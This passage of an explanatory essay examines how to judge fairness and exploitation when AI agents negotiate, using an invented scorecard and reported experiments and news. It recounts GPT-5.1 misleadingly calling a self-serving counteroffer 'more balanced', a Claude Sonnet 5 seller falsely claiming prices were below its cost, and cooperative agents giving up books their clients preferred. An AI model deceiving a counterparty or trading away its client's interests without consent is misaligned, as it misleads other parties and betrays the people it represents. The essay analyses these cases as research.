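| Loss-making deals where no deal was right | 2% | 6% | 4% |
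| Change in share for B's owner if C replaces B | +33 points | +19 points | +26 points |

The first two rows look excellent. They match here only because price is the sole term, so every deal realises the whole surplus.

A takes 80% of the realised surplus overall. It has the advantage in both roles, so the selling position can't explain the gap. If C replaced B, B's owner would get 46% of the surplus against A (last row). That would remove 26 of the 30 points between the actual split and the reference split.

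A chart beside the table would show the spread of shares better than a seventh entry with another average. For a social dilemma, the first row should give each agent's cooperation rate instead of a pooled rate.

### From inequality to exploitation

The smallest share and the distance from the reference split show that the division is unequal. The substitution row shows that the inequality depends on who represents B's owner. The loss-making deals are more serious, but B may have accepted them because it miscalculated.

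To call any of these outcomes exploitative, an evaluator needs a reason to think the reference split is fair and evidence that A took unfair advantage. Further tests can provide some of that evidence. For example, the evaluator could repeat the sales from A to B, keeping B's limit at 100 and adding only a message telling A that B's owner needs the item today. If the average price rises from 94 to 98, A is charging for urgency. That might be enough on Vrousalis's account if the need is serious and B's owner has nowhere else to buy the item, but on Wertheimer's account the evaluator would still need to know the competitive price.

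Transcripts can show how an agent got its terms. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' trading games, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they settled on more even terms. Because the outcome was not exploitative, an evaluator who looked only at final shares would miss the misleading offer, and a similar one might succeed against a weaker agent.

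### Does attention to division cost agreements?

Recording how agents divide the surplus doesn't reduce the number of deals, but agents that insist on better terms may lose some. Suppose B's owner switches to C, and C reaches agreement with A in 92% of cases, compared with 97% for B. The two owners together then lose a further 5% of the possible surplus. B's owner still does much better with C, getting about 42% of the possible surplus instead of 19%, while A's owner drops from 78% to 50%. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how much efficiency one would give up for a more equal split.

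Some loss may be unavoidable when both sides have private limits. Qian and colleagues note that in this case no bargaining procedure can guarantee both that the parties realise every possible gain and that they have no reason to misrepresent what they want. A self-interested agent has to risk losing some good deals to find out whether better terms are available.

But agreement and equality can coexist. When copies of Claude Opus 5.5 bargained with exact information, the average Nash product of their deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. For GPT-6 Sol, it rose from 0.06 to 0.83. Several other models also reached more equal terms when they had time to respond to each other. Grok 4.7 did not, and its sellers still took 98.7% when they spoke first.

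The effect of full disclosure also depends on the size of the surplus. When different models bargained over a surplus of at most 15, full disclosure improved the score of every pairing. The main difficulty in these cases is finding a price both sides accept, and exact figures solve it. When the surplus was over 35, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 did worse with full disclosure, by 13 to 28 points, while the other three did slightly to moderately better. More information therefore seems most useful when agents might otherwise miss a deal, and riskiest when the surplus is large.

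Near-universal agreement may also be fairly easy to achieve in simple settings. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models negotiating either in free conversation or under a fixed format for offers and replies. Agreement was about 97% and 93% in free conversation and 100% for both models under the fixed format, a difference of only one or two deals with 30 negotiations per condition. The paper's main measures are efficiency, honesty about values, agreement and the number of turns, none of which gives each side's share. Adding that figure would take almost no extra work, since the researchers already know what each agent's outcome is worth.

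### Should an agent press its advantage?

A person who hires a negotiator usually wants the best terms available. If the agent holds back, it gives its client's money to a stranger without asking the client. Restraint may also favour the party that already has the advantage. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, points out that a car dealer can control which prices it discloses and on what conditions, so a buyer with a capable agent may still be at a disadvantage. Kern's interviewee has an interest in this argument, since they run a company that negotiates for car buyers, but the argument is reasonable. An agent that always aimed for an equal split could leave its client worse off against a business that did not.

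In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how they serve a client while respecting the other side. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the report, describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding its counterpart's interests. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account, Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. The open questions include how often an agent should consult its client and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. The sources are unnamed and Anthropic declined to comment, so the reporting is evidence of what the company is considering, not of any policy.

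An Anthropic experiment in September, which 凤凰网 also describes, shows the conflict on a small scale. Employees gave their agents ranked lists of books they wanted, and the agents traded for them. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better. Some cooperative agents accepted books lower on their clients' lists so that every participant would get one. Many people would approve of that among colleagues, but the agents were giving up books their clients preferred, and a client who wanted a particular book might reasonably object.

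The case for restraint is strongest when all the agents are considered together. In the invented meta-game, each owner does better with a hard agent, and 40% of negotiations fail as a result. A developer whose agents represent both buyers and sellers could avoid this by making all of them less aggressive, which no single owner could do. But if only one developer did this, its clients would be exposed to other developers' hard agents.

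Developers also have commercial reasons to be cautious. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it could face large and unpredictable legal claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

Limits on an agent's methods are easier to defend than limits on its share. A client's interest doesn't justify lying, which doesn't always help the client. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below the seller's cost. It later rejected 26 for the same false reason, and both sides got nothing.

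But a rule against deception would not help B's owner in the scorecard if A won its 80% through patience and high opening prices. A limit on shares would help, but setting one would require a reference split that both sides accept and knowledge of reservation prices that neither wants to reveal.

凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. A client could use it to specify how hard the agent should bargain, so that any generosity would have the client's consent. The other party would not have agreed to anything, and might not know the agent's instructions.
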